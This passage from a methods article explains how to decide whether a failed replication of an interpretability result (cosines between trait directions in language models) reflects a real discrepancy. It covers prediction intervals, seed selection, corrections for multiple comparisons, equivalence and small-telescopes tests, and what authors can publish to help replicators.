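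A common mistake is to use the confidence interval for the replicator's mean instead. With five runs, that interval is 0.54 ± 0.04. It estimates where the true mean lies, and a single new run would land inside it only about 68% of the time, so a value of 0.62 outside the interval is weaker evidence of a discrepancy than it may seem. In Spence and Stanley's simulations, where both studies had the same sample size, a 95% confidence interval from the first study contained the second study's mean only 83–84% of the time.

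The prediction interval assumes that the published run came from a process with the same mean and spread as the replicator's. If the original study used half as many texts, its error variance was probably about twice as large. With 20 runs by the replicator, this increases the half-width from 0.06 to 0.09, and 0.62 falls inside the interval again. Less data also lowers reliability, so the replicator should adjust both cosines to the same ceiling before comparing them. The replicator's runs must also vary everything that could have differed in the original, including the prompts and responses, because changing only a probe's fitting seed can make the interval far too narrow.

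*Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* (2026) reproduced an earlier model's accuracy on 128 data sets and reran the ones with the largest gaps under four more seeds. One data set, PLAID, remained "an unresolved exception", with an accuracy of 34.9 ± 10.1% over five seeds against a published 56.1%. Calculating the prediction interval changes this verdict, because it runs from about 4% to 66% and the published figure could therefore be an ordinary run. However, an interval that wide is hardly evidence that the two results agree.

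### When the headline run is not typical

A published run can be unrepresentative even if nobody chose it for its result. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that ranks the parts of a model by how much they contribute to a task. The main results use seed 42, and an appendix adds two more seeds. On a set of hard science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, seed 42 scored 2.99, while the mean over the three seeds was 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so the other two runs must each have scored about 2.25.

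There is no sign that the researchers picked seed 42 for its score, and 42 is a common default. On the other eleven combinations of task and model, its score was within 0.08 of the three-seed mean. But someone who replicated only the science questions would probably have found a gap of about 0.7 and might have suspected an error. Three seeds are too few to show how unusual 2.99 is, because no value in a set of three can be more than 1.15 standard deviations from the mean, and 2.99 is at that limit.

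Deliberate selection causes a more predictable bias. If the original group ran ten seeds and published the highest cosine, that value would exceed the upper limit of an otherwise correct 95% interval 22% of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰) instead of 2.5%, even if both sides used identical code. If the replicator knows there were ten runs, the appropriate upper limit is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. In the example this is 0.54 + 2.8 × 0.03 = 0.624, so a published 0.62 would be unremarkable however many seeds the replicator ran. A replicator who finds that the published result is more favorable than their own should therefore ask the original group how many runs they made and how they chose which one to report.

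### Comparing many layers or pairs

Seven directions have 21 pairwise cosines. If these were independent, the chance that at least one published value fell outside its 95% prediction interval would be 66%, even with no real discrepancy. For 32 independent values, one per layer, it would be 81%.

The simplest remedy is to decide before the replication which cosine the paper's conclusion depends on, and to test only that one. A replicator who tests several can instead divide the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 21 comparisons, this widens the interval in the example from ±0.09 to ±0.23 for five runs and from ±0.06 to ±0.11 for 20 runs.

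The Holm–Bonferroni method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Arora and colleagues applied it when comparing their method with 18 others on 12 combinations of task and model. Their method beat most of the others on all 12. With 12 pairs, the lowest possible Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0005, which becomes 0.009 when multiplied by 18. The largest p-value, 0.027, stayed the same because Holm–Bonferroni multiplies the largest by 1.

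Both corrections are conservative when the comparisons are correlated, as they are for neighbouring layers and for cosines with a common direction. A permutation test accounts for this correlation. The replicator adds the published set of cosines to the k sets from their own runs, one per run, then compares each set with the average of the rest and records its largest deviation in standard deviations. If the published set has the largest deviation, the p-value is 1/(k + 1). The replicator therefore needs at least 19 runs to reach a p-value of 0.05.

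### Agreement needs its own test

A published value can fall inside the prediction interval because the original result and the replication agree, or because the measurements are too noisy to show a difference, so falling inside the interval does not by itself establish a successful replication. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call confusing these two cases one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

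Drug regulators faced the same problem in deciding whether a generic drug reaches the blood as effectively as the original. They usually tested for a difference and accepted the generic if they found none, provided the test had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference that mattered. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that this method could favor less precise studies. If differences under 20 units were acceptable and the observed difference was 10, the method accepted the generic when the standard error was 6, but not when it was 2.

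Schuirmann recommended assessing equivalence with two one-sided tests. Experts first set an equivalence margin, the largest difference in either direction they would still count as agreement. One test then checks whether the true difference is below the upper margin, and the other checks whether it is above the lower one. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval entirely within the margins.

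Combined with an ordinary test for a difference, this gives four possible outcomes, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. The examples below use a standard deviation of 0.03 and a margin of 0.05, and assume that both sides report the same number of runs:

| Runs per side | Gap between means | 90% interval for the gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | −0.006 to 0.026 | Agreement |
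| 20 | 0.03 | 0.014 to 0.046 | A detectable difference, but within the margin |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.064 to 0.096 | A difference larger than the margin |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.005 to 0.065 | Undecided |

A single published run severely limits this test. Even if the replicator makes unlimited runs and their average matches the published value exactly, the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. With s = 0.03, the replicator can't establish agreement to within less than 0.049. More results from the original study would narrow the interval.

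The margin should depend on the claim. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking, among other questions, how small an effect could be and still support the theory. In their example, an acidity change of 0.3 pH units would explain a loss of muscle force, so they set the margin at 0.1. For Nghiem and colleagues' trait directions, a shift of 0.20 would remove the weakest opposition, so a third of that, about 0.07, would be a reasonable margin. A claim that depends on the exact ranking of several close cosines would need a much smaller margin.

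The replicator has to set the margin for a successful replication before seeing the result. Han and Qu (2026) did so in *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap*, a study of a small sequence-prediction model. They allowed a deviation of 20% from the published error of 0.343. The errors in their four runs were 35%, 36%, 2% and 27% above the published value, so only one run was within the margin.

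If we treat those four runs as independent, their 95% prediction interval is 0.24 to 0.62. This includes 0.343, so the runs establish neither a discrepancy nor agreement. The runs at 2% and 27% used the same seed but different versions of PyTorch and CUDA, so Han and Qu couldn't separate chance from the effect of the software.

### Could the original study have detected the effect?

Some papers claim only that a relation exists, such as two traits having a cosine above the null value. A replicator who finds a cosine near the null value needs to know whether the result contradicts the claim or is just imprecise. *Small telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) introduced a test for this, which compares the replication with what the original study could detect.

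The test uses the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation experiment, explains the choice of 33% as odds of 2 to 1 against the original study detecting the effect. If the replication shows that the true effect is smaller than this size, the effect may still exist, but the original data were poor evidence for it.

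Suppose a paper reports a cosine of 0.12 from 100 pairs of texts, with a standard error of 0.05 and a null value of zero. An estimated cosine is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens a third of the time when the true cosine is 1.52 standard errors. The threshold is therefore 1.52 × 0.05 = 0.076. A replicator with 250 pairs has a standard error of about 0.032, so the upper end of their 90% interval is 0.052 above their estimate.

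If the replicator measures 0.01, the upper end of the interval is 0.062. This is below the detection threshold of 0.076, so the relation is too weak for the original study to have detected reliably. If they measure 0.04, the upper end is 0.092. The replication is then uninformative, because it rules out neither zero nor a detectable relation.

The 250 pairs follow the rule in Simonsohn's *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (2013), which is to use 2.5 times the original sample. If the true effect is zero, this gives about an 80% chance of a clear result. Basing the sample size on the published effect is risky because journals favour significant results, so published effects are too large on average.

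The test needs an adjustment for cosines because a cosine between noisy directions rises as reliability improves, whereas an ordinary effect size has the same expected value in a larger sample. The replicator should divide each cosine and its standard error by that cosine's noise ceiling before comparing the two results. Bootstrapping whole texts can supply the standard errors, and *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* describes how to run the entire test that way.

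The test matters little for a gap such as 0.62 versus 0.54. Both values are far above any plausible null value, so the claim that the two directions are related still holds even if the discrepancy is real.

### A minimum standard for calling a discrepancy real

Interpretability has no agreed rule for deciding whether a discrepancy is real. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's standards as still evolving and propose a general framework for evaluating interpretability claims. The standard below combines the checks from the preceding sections, and no organisation has adopted it.

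1. Run one fixed text through both implementations in fp32 and confirm that the activations match at every layer to within rounding error.
2. Match the texts, chat template, token positions and layer, and list every difference that remains.
3. Confirm that fitted directions have converged, and measure how often any SAE feature reappears under new seeds.
4. Calculate the null value and the reliability of both directions, and correct for any difference in the amount of data.
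5. Before looking at the result, fix the number of runs, the cosines to compare and the equivalence margin. Make at least seven runs, because with fewer the interval mostly reflects uncertainty about s.
6. Check that the published value is outside the prediction interval after correcting for the number of comparisons.
7. Run the authors' released code unchanged, if there is any.
8. Send the authors the results, ask how they chose the published run, and give them time to answer.

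If the replicator skips any of the first three checks, their own implementation remains a likely explanation. If the authors don't reply, the replicator can still call the discrepancy real, but should say that its cause is unknown. If the released code gives the published value, the number is reproducible, and the remaining problem is an undocumented difference between the two programs. If the model is closed, nobody outside the company can do the first check, so an outside replicator can conclude at most that the finding didn't carry over to another model.

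A careful replication can miss the published value and still be good work. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, scores attempts from 0 to 10. An agent that runs the right experiment soundly but clearly misses the target can earn 6, and one that narrowly misses it using the authors' own pipeline can earn 7.

### What rigour costs on large models

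Most of this standard is practical even for a large model. Comparing activations takes one short text. Seven runs of the persona-vector recipe take 1,400 responses, and runs with new fitting seeds can reuse saved activations. A replicator who can generate a few more responses should use them for new prompt pairs, because prompt pairs are the main source of sampling error in these vectors.

A few training runs can often show that a gap is within the noise, but proving that it is real usually takes many more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to confirm their largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They lacked the resources for either, but three seeds were enough to invalidate five conclusions they had already written down.

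Pooling variance estimates across measurements can narrow the prediction interval when there are few runs. With three runs, the interval extends 5.0 standard deviations to each side, mainly because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. Suppose the replicator measures ten cosines in each run and all ten vary by about the same amount. Averaging their variances gives up to 20 degrees of freedom instead of two, which shrinks the half-width to 2.4 standard deviations without more runs. The gain is smaller if the cosines have directions in common. Borrowing the standard deviation from a smaller model in the same family takes even less compute, but the write-up should state the assumption that both models vary by about the same amount.

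Adding seeds one at a time until the published value falls outside the interval makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. A safer plan is to fix two stages in advance, for example five runs and then 15 more if the first five are inconclusive, and to split the 5% error rate between them.

### What original authors can publish

The largest savings come from the original authors, who can provide most of what a replicator needs for very little effort. One direction with 4,096 entries takes up 16 kilobytes in fp32, and the averaged activations for 200 responses take up 3.3 megabytes. With those files, anyone can recompute the cosines, split the data and estimate the reliability without running the model. A paper should come with:

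- **Every run.** The cosine from each run, the number of runs and the reason for choosing the one in the headline.
- **Error bars with a stated meaning.** The checklist in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) asks authors to say which source of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.
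- **Stability.** The null value, the split-half cosine and the effect of changing the main settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends at least 100 bootstrap resamples for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, along with a justification of the settings.
- **Data.** The token IDs, a mask of the averaged positions, the per-text activations and the final directions. Developers of closed models can at least release the full table of cosines.
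- **The software environment.** *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a result that seemed to vary with the seed until the cause turned out to be an updated library. Its remedy is to record the model revision, the versions of the inference engine and CUDA, the kernel settings and a hash of the evaluation script.
- **An equivalence margin.** Lakens argues that the best person to specify the smallest effect that matters is the researcher who publishes the original result. For a cosine of 0.62, one sentence would do, such as "our conclusion would change if this value were below 0.4".
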